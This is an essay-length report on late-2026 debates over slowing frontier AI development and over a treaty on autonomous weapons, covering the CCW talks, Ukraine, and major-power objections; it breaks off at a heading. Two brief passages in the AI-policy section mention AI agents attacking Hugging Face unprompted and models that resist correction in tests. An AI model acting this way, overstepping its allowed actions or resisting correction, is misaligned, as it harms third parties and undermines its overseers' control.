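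The employees turned to government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer everyone to slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever its rivals do.

Amodei went further in September. He wants companies to slow how quickly their models become more capable, though not to stop training them. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked. He proposes that each company first give independent evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Because laws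 take time, he wants companies to begin voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

By 30 November he had outlined a law. It includes risk assessments, independent testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

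OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. The company asks for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

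The September paper with Hinton and Bengio puts more weight on what governments should do. It proposes requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and placing auditors inside them, as American regulators already do with nuclear plants and banks. GovAI also lists a speed limit on capabilities, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and emergency plans. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had already signed a stricter statement in 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a bill that would make the ban permanent, according to Common Dreams.

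Outsiders have had trouble checking what the companies do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training it delayed, and that the company published its proposal for a law eleven days after its shares began trading. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a claim that Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast as it did last year. Amodei could be sincere even if all of this is true, since a company has reason to keep developing AI until its rivals stop, but voluntary promises would then be a poor substitute for law.

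The law would also need to be enforceable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could write one risk assessment to satisfy the law and use another document for its real decisions. He also reports that the evaluators companies have let in lack the full access that employees have. Mowshowitz wants stricter rules than Amodei does, so he is not arguing for delay.

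### When a rule pays for itself

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, e the share of that risk which a rule removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the yearly cost of the rule. On average the rule prevents a loss of p × e × L each year, so it pays if

p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (e × L).

Suppose the rule costs $20 billion a year and removes 10 per cent of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. Then e × L is $1 trillion, and the rule breaks even when p is 2 per cent a year. These numbers and the variations below are illustrative.

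| Case | Yearly cost (C) | Risk removed (e) | Loss (L) | Break-even p, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 billion | 10% | $10 trillion | 2% |
| Cheaper rule | $1 billion | 10% | $10 trillion | 0.1% |
| Costlier rule | $200 billion | 10% | $10 trillion | 20% |
| Less effective rule | $20 billion | 1% | $10 trillion | 20% |
| More effective rule | $20 billion | 50% | $10 trillion | 0.4% |
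| Larger loss | $20 billion | 10% | $1,000 trillion | 0.02% |

A yearly risk of 2 per cent is high, and adds up to about 18 per cent over a decade. But a loss of $10 trillion is less than a tenth of the world's yearly output, so the starting case is something like a severe pandemic. Extinction would be far worse than even the $1,000 trillion loss in the last row.

Economists can make a reasonable estimate of C from what companies spend to comply and what they lose through delay. Few sceptics deny that L would be enormous. Most of the dispute is therefore about p and e, and people talk much less about e. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. That would make e negative, so a larger p or L would make the rule worse. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, and rejects the view of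 AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This implies that e can be large. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have an e close to zero if the danger were a general-purpose model escaping from a laboratory.

The formula treats each year separately, so it leaves out the value of being able to act later. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that p is really 5 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that it is zero. The average is 0.5 per cent, too low to justify the rule in the starting case. Suppose also that better reporting and monitoring would let a government find out the truth within a year. If the danger proved real, the rule would prevent $50 billion of losses a year for $20 billion, a net gain of $30 billion. A one-in-ten chance of that gain is worth $3 billion for each year the rule remains in force, so the government could sensibly spend up to $3 billion on reporting and monitoring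 even if it expected to use the rule for only one year.

This is roughly what the employees' letter asks for. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes similar advice from the research organisation RAND, which wants the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, though RAND's aim is geopolitical advantage. This approach works only if the evidence arrives in time. If AI went from harmless to uncontrollable within a few months, the government would learn of the danger too late to act on it.

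### What experts estimate

Surveys of researchers do not settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. When it asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, and the researchers were probably giving rough impressions rather than calculated probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more.

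Forecasts of timing vary similarly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The September paper cites projections that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame. The gap in dates overstates the disagreement, because an intelligence explosion requires AI to master only one occupation, while the institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical one.

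For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about automated AI research. Interviews can bring out people's reasons better than a questionnaire, but 25 people are too few to represent the field, and they spoke before the events of 2026.

The formula uses yearly risks, so such figures have to be converted first. In the forecasting tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, which is about 0.04 per cent a year if spread evenly. The median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent is about 0.005 per cent a year. With a loss of $1,000 trillion, the $20 billion rule breaks even at a yearly risk of 0.02 per cent, so the expert should support it and the superforecaster should not. If the rule removed only 1 per cent of the risk, the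 break-even would rise to 0.2 per cent and the expert should oppose it too. Spreading the risk evenly is also crude, because the risk would presumably be concentrated in the years when much more capable systems first appear.

### Whether a large enough loss can justify anything

If L has no upper limit, then p × e × L can exceed any cost, however small p is. In an extreme version of this problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money. If you accept this reasoning, anyone can take your money by inventing a large enough threat. The same reasoning would justify contradictory laws, such as a ban on AI because it might kill everyone and a requirement that governments speed up its development because it might prevent a plague that would kill everyone.

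The simplest reply is to put a ceiling on L. If a rule is worth its cost when the loss is $10 trillion, its supporters need not mention extinction, but if it is worth its cost only when the loss is infinite, a government has good reason to reject it. Supporters can also answer that the risk is too high for this to be a case of Pascal's mugging, which involves minute chances. Evan Hubinger's estimate is more than 10 per cent within a decade, or about 1 per cent a year. But such a number is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's critique, so supporters also need evidence of a mechanism, such as models that resist correction in tests.

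A fair calculation must also count the unlikely disasters that a rule might cause, so a large L doesn't by itself settle whether to regulate. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. According to Exame, the September paper warns that a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every company except its favourite.

The objection is strongest against expensive rules. A reporting duty that cost $1 billion a year and removed 10 per cent of the risk of a $10 trillion loss would break even at a p of only 0.1 per cent a year. A permanent ban on superintelligence might cost $1 trillion a year in lost medicine and economic growth. Even if it halved the risk of a $1,000 trillion loss, it would break even at 0.2 per cent a year, about five times the median expert's figure from 2022 and a fifth of Hubinger's.

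## The view that weapons already in use are the reason to regulate

The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their case does not depend on superintelligence being possible, because it concerns machines that armies already own. They argue that the law of war assumes a person decides what to attack, and that states should agree, before careless use becomes normal, on how far software may take over that decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wants a treaty. In May 2025 he called machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*.

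The argument still involves a modest forecast. The ICRC writes that armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often with an operator who can step in. It worries that armies are relaxing these limits while they add AI. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflict zones but are not yet widespread, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Supporters of a treaty see the few reported strikes in Ukraine as the start of a trend, and they want rules while the trend can still be influenced.

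### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and even the states that oppose a treaty accept this. Its three main rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precaution. These are easiest to follow when the attacker knows what the target is and when and where the weapon will strike, but the user of an autonomous weapon knows this only roughly.

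Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or their property. A tank is a military objective by nature, since it has no civilian use, but a bus becomes one only while it serves a military purpose, such as carrying soldiers. A target profile can describe the shape of a bus but not the people inside it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that had carried troops but returned to civilian use before the weapon struck it. People are harder to classify than vehicles. The law protects soldiers once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but their uniforms may look the same on camera before and after.

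Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both depend on the circumstances. Destroying a fuel truck on an empty road at night may harm nobody else, while destroying the same truck outside a clinic at noon could kill dozens of patients. A commander who knows only that the drone will attack a fuel truck somewhere in the district cannot weigh the harm against the advantage. According to the ICRC, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

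Suppose a drone is allowed to search a road for two hours, and a truck might stop at any of 20 places along it. If the situation at each place can change every ten minutes, the commander has 240 situations to judge instead of one. Halving both the length of road and the time would reduce that to 60, which is why the ICRC wants limits on area and duration.

The rule of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. Once jamming has cut the link to a drone, nobody can call off its attack. But before the link failed, the crew could have set a smaller search area, waited for a better moment or used a drone controlled by cable. Those options weaken the argument an army might make, that the law requires only what is feasible and a crew without a radio link can do nothing more.

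Soldiers have long attacked people they could not see. A gunner who shells a crossroads 20 kilometres away may not know who is standing there, but he has chosen the place and the moment, so he has one situation to judge. The user of an autonomous drone knows less, and the user of a mine knows less still, because a mine may wait for years. The history of mines supports the ICRC's case. States first restricted anti-personnel mines and later agreed on a treaty that bans them, although several countries near Russia have since left it.

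### How a good detector can attack mostly the wrong things

Errors in target recognition matter more when lawful targets are rare. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real drone, that a drone's camera sees 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. The software detects 95 per cent of these, or 19. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 objects, or 49. If the drone attacks everything it flags, it attacks 68 objects, and only 19 of them, about 28 per cent, are lawful targets.

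The general formula is

share of attacks that are lawful = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of objects that are lawful targets, d is the share of those that the software detects, and f is the share of all other objects that it wrongly flags. The table keeps d at 95 per cent and changes the other two.

| Lawful targets among the objects (b) | Other objects wrongly flagged (f) | Share of attacks that are lawful |
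|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 28% |
| 2% | 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 20% | 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |

Engineers could raise the share of flagged objects that are lawful targets from 28 to 95 per cent by making the software 50 times less likely to raise a false alarm. A commander could get the same result with the original software by sending the drone only to places where half of the objects are lawful targets. The ICRC does not make this calculation, but the result supports its view that where an army uses a weapon matters as much as how well the weapon works.

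Having a person check each flag also helps. If the reviewer approved all 19 correct flags and rejected nine in ten of the wrong ones, about 79 per cent of attacks would be on lawful targets. This assumes the reviewer has time to look properly, which may not be true in the last seconds of a flight.

The example shows that "95 per cent accurate" means little until the manufacturer explains how often the software raises false alarms and where the army will use it. Tests on a range full of tanks would hide the problem, so the ICRC asks for tests in realistic and varied surroundings. The example does not mean that 72 per cent of attacks would kill civilians, because many of the wrongly flagged objects could be bushes or burnt-out trucks, and hitting those only wastes a drone. Nor does it show that machines are worse than soldiers, since a frightened soldier at a checkpoint can make the same kind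 of error when nearly everyone who approaches is harmless.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

Humanitarian law places duties on states and people, not on machines. Some states think this leaves an accountability gap, where an autonomous weapon could kill unlawfully and nobody would be answerable. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks in Geneva, described their concern to Reuters, whose article ThePrint carried.

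The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, illustrates the gap with the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians. The crew had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, so it had chosen a type of object rather than a victim. International criminal law requires intent, so a court would struggle to convict anyone for deaths the crew neither wanted nor foresaw. If a drone flies without a link, investigators may also be unable to find out what its software detected.

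Other lawyers reply that the people who launch a weapon are responsible for what it does and for judging beforehand whether it will attack lawfully. The ICRC partly agrees, since it holds that people remain accountable for these judgements and cannot hand them over to a machine. On this view, a commander who releases a drone over a town with little idea of what it will attack has probably broken the law, whatever the software does next.

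This reply is convincing about the commander's duty but less so about punishment, because breaking a rule of war is not always a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. If a commander knew that a drone's software was often wrong and launched it over a town anyway, a court might convict him under the tribunal's standard but acquit him under the International Criminal Court's statute.

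The gap also existed before AI, since a pilot who honestly mistakes a wedding for a convoy will usually escape punishment. But investigators can ask the pilot what he saw and why he fired, whereas an autonomous drone that destroyed itself while out of contact may leave them with no witness or recording.

A treaty could make this easier without creating a new crime. If it banned armies from using such weapons where civilians are present, investigators would only have to establish where the crew sent the drone and who was living there, not what anyone intended. Castellanos-Jankiewicz would also make the companies that build these systems liable, which the experts' text of September 2026 does not do.

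### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban the autonomous weapons that they think no army can use lawfully, and to set conditions for all others.

The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons would cover, for example, a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because its behaviour may no longer match what testers saw. Its ban on weapons that target people would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the treaty against anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch (2022) would also ban weapons that target people, but its other ban covers systems that inherently lack "meaningful human control". The ICRC's test is probably easier to apply, because engineers can measure how predictable a weapon is, while governments may disagree for years about what "meaningful"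 means.

The ICRC would let armies use the remaining weapons only against targets that are military objectives by nature, only away from civilians, and only for a limited time and in a limited area. It would also require supervision by someone who can switch the weapons off in time.

In Ukraine, these rules would not affect a drone with terminal guidance whose pilot has marked the target. They would allow a drone that searches for tanks by itself, within limits, on a stretch of front that civilians have left. They would prohibit one that searches for fuel tanks at petrol stations, because a fuel tank there is not a military objective by nature, even if an army sometimes fills its trucks from it.

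The proposal would ban drones that hunt soldiers on their own everywhere, even over trenches that no civilian has approached for months. This is its most demanding restriction on armies, and the danger to civilians alone cannot justify it. The ICRC says it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that weapons designed to recognise people would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Many campaigners object on moral grounds to a machine deciding to kill a human being. Better software could reduce the risk to soldiers who surrender, but it would not answer the moral objection.

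### Twelve years of talks

The CCW talks began in 2014 with the first of three informal meetings of experts. In 2016 states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any one state can block the group's decisions.

At the December 2021 review conference, a majority of states wanted to open negotiations on binding rules, and 40 countries had already called for new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing the negotiations. The conference agreed only on ten days of further talks in 2022.

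In October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The CCW instead gave the experts three years to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this committed the convention to low ambitions, with ten days of meetings a year.

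### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts' last session was due to end on Friday 4 September 2026. That evening In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting continue past its deadline, and the group adopted its text by consensus during the night. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, requires human judgement and control, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Most states had wanted to drop the word "lethal" from the description. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, names China, Israel, Russia and the United States among the few that insisted on keeping it.

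In den Bosch explained the description to the delegates shortly before they adopted it, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He said that whether a weapon falls within it depends on what the weapon can do, not on what its designer intended. By that test, the Altius drone might count as an autonomous weapon even when an operator approves every strike, since it can reportedly attack without one. He also made nearly the same distinction as the Pentagon's directive between a weapon sent against a particular formation, which falls outside the description, and one that selects its own targets within a class of object.

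GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, restricted these weapons to military objectives by nature. The version that the experts received in July omitted this restriction and did not ban targeting people. The ICRC objected to both omissions in August but still considered the draft good enough to start negotiations.

On 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph partly about manufacturing. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text.

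More changes followed before the text was final. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. It does not say which state asked for which change. The final text no longer mentions:

- the design and development of the weapons
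- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- international law other than humanitarian law.

The loss of the predictability and reliability requirements probably matters most. The ICRC had called them essential because they turned the general ban on indiscriminate weapons into something engineers could test. Presenting the result a week later, In den Bosch said the text still required that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That standard is weaker, because a crew might understand that a drone's software is often wrong and still meet it.

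The narrower legal scope also matters, because human rights law strictly limits when police may kill. A text confined to humanitarian law barely covers a police force that buys such a weapon.

Even the surviving text creates no new duties. Turkey stated for the record that it read every "must" as a reference to existing obligations, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but called the result a solid basis for negotiations. The agreement still had value because 128 states with very different armies had accepted a common description of the weapons.

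### How many states want a treaty

News reports give numbers between 76 and 163 for the states that support new rules, and the numbers measure different things.

The lowest count comes from the September session. Human Rights Watch, citing Stop Killer Robots, reported that 76 states had expressed support for moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties in August, so the group grew by four during the final session.

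Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that had expressed support for a treaty by the end of the review conference in November, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, puts the number at around 100 and says these countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The two counts probably cover mostly the same countries. The rise since September may be real, but some of it could reflect the difference between supporting a treaty in a speech and agreeing to negotiate from a particular text.

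The figure of 163 comes from a vote in New York on 29 October 2026, when the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. All 193 UN members can vote in the committee, whether or not they belong to the CCW, and its resolutions are not binding. A government can therefore easily vote yes without promising to join a treaty. The vote is good evidence that few states openly oppose negotiations, but weaker evidence that 163 would accept limits on their own armies.

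### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on binding rules. In early October, the United States had proposed a five-year process to produce a non-binding instrument. The ICRC and the campaigners wanted the work finished in one year.

The delegates met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on Saturday the 21st. They gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international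 'killer robots' pact*, or to "elaborate" one, according to the Associated Press. A dispute over procedure prevented the conference from formally reviewing the convention, as it had met to do.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both reactions are reasonable. The experts now have a mandate to produce an instrument, rather than only elements of one as in 2023, but the states that opposed a binding treaty in November can oppose it again in 2028.

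The two-part idea remains, at least in outline. Thöni said the talks would clarify which weapons humanitarian law already prohibits and which states can regulate. This may leave little room for the ban the ICRC proposes on weapons that target people, since the ICRC presents it as an addition to existing law.

Supporters who do not want to wait could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In December 2016, the Assembly voted to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and the treaty was ready the following July. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

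## The view that new limits would bind only those who obey them

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and in practice only those that comply. Some people accept that software already steers weapons and will soon do more, but they think new limits would restrain careful armies but not careless ones. They often cite Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia and fights under constant jamming. Many people there doubt that Russia would honour a new agreement.

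### An outnumbered army under jamming

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre at Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says AI already helps Ukrainian troops hold positions, lose fewer soldiers and counter a larger army. Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026) also reports his warning that democracies that do not invest in such systems may become unable to defend themselves.

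A pilot who steers a drone all the way to its target can attack with only one at a time, and usually loses it if jamming cuts the link. If software flies the last stretch, the pilot loses fewer drones to jamming. If software also finds the target, the pilot can launch one drone and start preparing the next. Both changes help an army that is short of people.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk runs two Ukrainian companies that build AI drones. The pilot of his Lupynis drone chooses the target, and software flies the last 500 metres. He argues in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, "we've lost", because machines decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes or longer. He adds that if Ukraine loses, it will have no chance to argue about the ethics of AI.

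The ICRC's proposed treaty would not restrict the Lupynis, but it would affect the next step, a drone that finds its own target. The treaty would require a crew to be able to switch such a drone off, which they could not do once jamming had cut the link. It would therefore forbid autonomy under jamming, which is when Ukraine has most reason to want it. Azhnyuk's point about speed applies best to drones that shoot down other drones, but the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. Read strictly, that would rule out an autonomous interceptor over Kyiv. States could write an exception for weapons that attack only incoming drones and missiles, but supporters of a treaty would have to agree to it.

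Some people go further and call autonomy a moral duty. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes their argument that a government must take its soldiers out of danger if it can. Much of this argument supports remote control, though, because a pilot several kilometres away is already safer than an infantryman. Autonomy protects soldiers further only if it lets fewer pilots do the work or destroys more of the enemy before the infantry has to fight. The argument also doesn't account for the people the software mistakes for soldiers.

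Necessity is a strong argument, but it has no obvious limit, and Russian commanders can make it too. *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, an AI Frontiers article based on time spent with drone units, describes a "race to the bottom" in which soldiers put on civilian clothes to escape drones. That makes it harder for software or pilots to tell soldiers from civilians. If "the enemy does it" were enough, it would also justify poison gas. Defenders of autonomous drones therefore need to show that these weapons make enough difference to the war to outweigh the danger, which few would claim for gas.

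### Ukraine's warnings, rules and votes

Ukrainian leaders have also made some of the strongest statements against AI weapons. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world was in the most destructive arms race in history and needed global rules on AI in weapons. According to NPR, he has since warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

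Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that "humanity is losing control", though he called this a subjective opinion. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* reports that he is also urging allies to build drone forces faster and wants Britain to create a separate military branch for drones. His predictions about timing are not reliable. In September 2024 he predicted that Ukrainian drones would no longer need human pilots within six to eight months, and most still need them.

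A person can consistently ask for rules that bind everyone and keep building weapons until such rules exist. Leaders who want a slower race in commercial AI reason the same way. It is harder to say what Ukraine has ruled out for itself in the meantime. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Ministry of Defence rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the last stage of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The Austrian newspaper Krone writes that keeping a human in the loop is a principle of the Ukrainian forces, not a law.

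Ukraine has at least partly chosen this looseness. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that Ukraine does not put ethical questions first and has not adopted rules that would limit the technology. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, from the American research institute CSIS, adds that Ukraine simplified its procedures to bring in new technology faster and has no long-term strategy for military AI.

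The existing rule of keeping a human in the loop may also restrain less than it seems to. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to a faster machine. The Cipher Brief raises a similar concern about targets that appear faster than anyone can review them. This weakens the claim that Ukraine already restrains itself, but it also counts against a treaty that would only require a person to press a button.

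Ukraine's votes at the United Nations are mixed too. In December 2023 it supported the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), a resolution that mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A year later it abstained on the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. The roll call does not record their reasons, but all these countries have cause to fear Russia. In 2025 the Assembly called for work towards "future negotiations". Ukraine either voted in favour or did not vote, since the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does not list it among the states that opposed the resolution or abstained.

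| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Ukraine | United States | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | For | For | Against | Abstained |
| December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Abstained | For | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | For or not voting | Against | Against | Against |
| October 2026 (First Committee) | 163, 5, 9 | Not against | Against | Against | Against |

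The last row comes from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, which names all five opponents but only some of the states that abstained. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one at the CCW review conference in November 2026. So Ukraine did not lead the opposition to new limits, even though its situation provides the best argument against them.

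Individual Ukrainians are often more sceptical than their diplomats. Vadym Kushnikov, who runs the military news site Militarnyi, told Krone that Europe should invest in such weapons itself, because strong capabilities were probably the only defence against them.

### Why the United States, Russia and Israel object

These three states share the argument that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, but their other reasons differ. Glavcom's *Країни ООН відклали рішення про заборону бойової зброї зі штучним інтелектом* reports that diplomats and campaigners expected all three to resist in November because of that shared argument.

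The United States set out the most developed case in a March 2018 working paper for the CCW experts, which argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. A munition could disarm itself if it failed to find its target, and software could show commanders where civilians were. A machine could also wait before firing, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first to stay alive. A broad ban might prohibit weapons that kill fewer bystanders than those they replace. The argument is sound for some weapons, such as a missile that destroys itself after missing a ship, but it depends on how armies use them. Drones cheap enough to launch in thousands may well hit more wrong targets in total, even if each one is more accurate than a shell.

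American policy has since hardened against international rules in general. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, when it spoke of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path". The 2025 resolution was far short of a ban; Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as an effort to understand the consequences of military AI. In 2026 the United States preferred non-binding guidelines. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* connects this preference with Secretary of State Marco Rubio's warning against "quoting laws to men with swords". Rubio was not talking about autonomous weapons, but his phrase fits the general outlook.

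Russia has said for years that existing law is enough, and Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* reported this in 2018. At the time, Russia was ready to accept a French and German proposal for a political declaration on the key role of people. In a 2019 working paper for the CCW, it said that automation could reduce errors caused by an operator's physical or mental state. Russia objected in November 2023, when explaining its vote in New York, that a General Assembly resolution would undermine the CCW's expert group, according to a United Nations summary.

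Russia's conduct in Geneva casts doubt on the sincerity of that last objection. The Straits Times reports that on 16 November 2026 the Russian delegation held up the CCW's own review conference by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* adds that Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Russians delayed deliberately, while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. An obvious attraction of the CCW for Russia is its veto there.

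Israel has put more weight on the judgement of the people who develop and use the weapon. It told the CCW experts in 2018 that people would exercise judgement when they designed, programmed, tested and approved an autonomous weapon, and again when they decided to use it. On this view, the software only does what people built it to do. This is a fair description of a program that recognises tanks. But proportionality depends on facts such as whether a nearby bus is full of children, and an engineer who tests the program months before an attack cannot judge that.

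All three versions of the claim that existing law is enough share a weakness. If new rules only repeated existing law, a state that obeys the law would give up nothing by accepting them. A state that still refuses must expect the rules to forbid something it considers lawful, or fear that others will read vague wording that way. Either can be a respectable reason to refuse, and the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would go beyond existing law.

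Opposition to binding rules also extends beyond these three states. The Insider and RBC-Ukraine, both citing the Guardian, list Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among those that wanted a non-binding text in November. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, names France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a timetable to negotiate binding rules. The reports conflict on France and Germany, and governments that support a treaty in principle may well have accepted a non-binding text during the talks.

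### What an inspector could see

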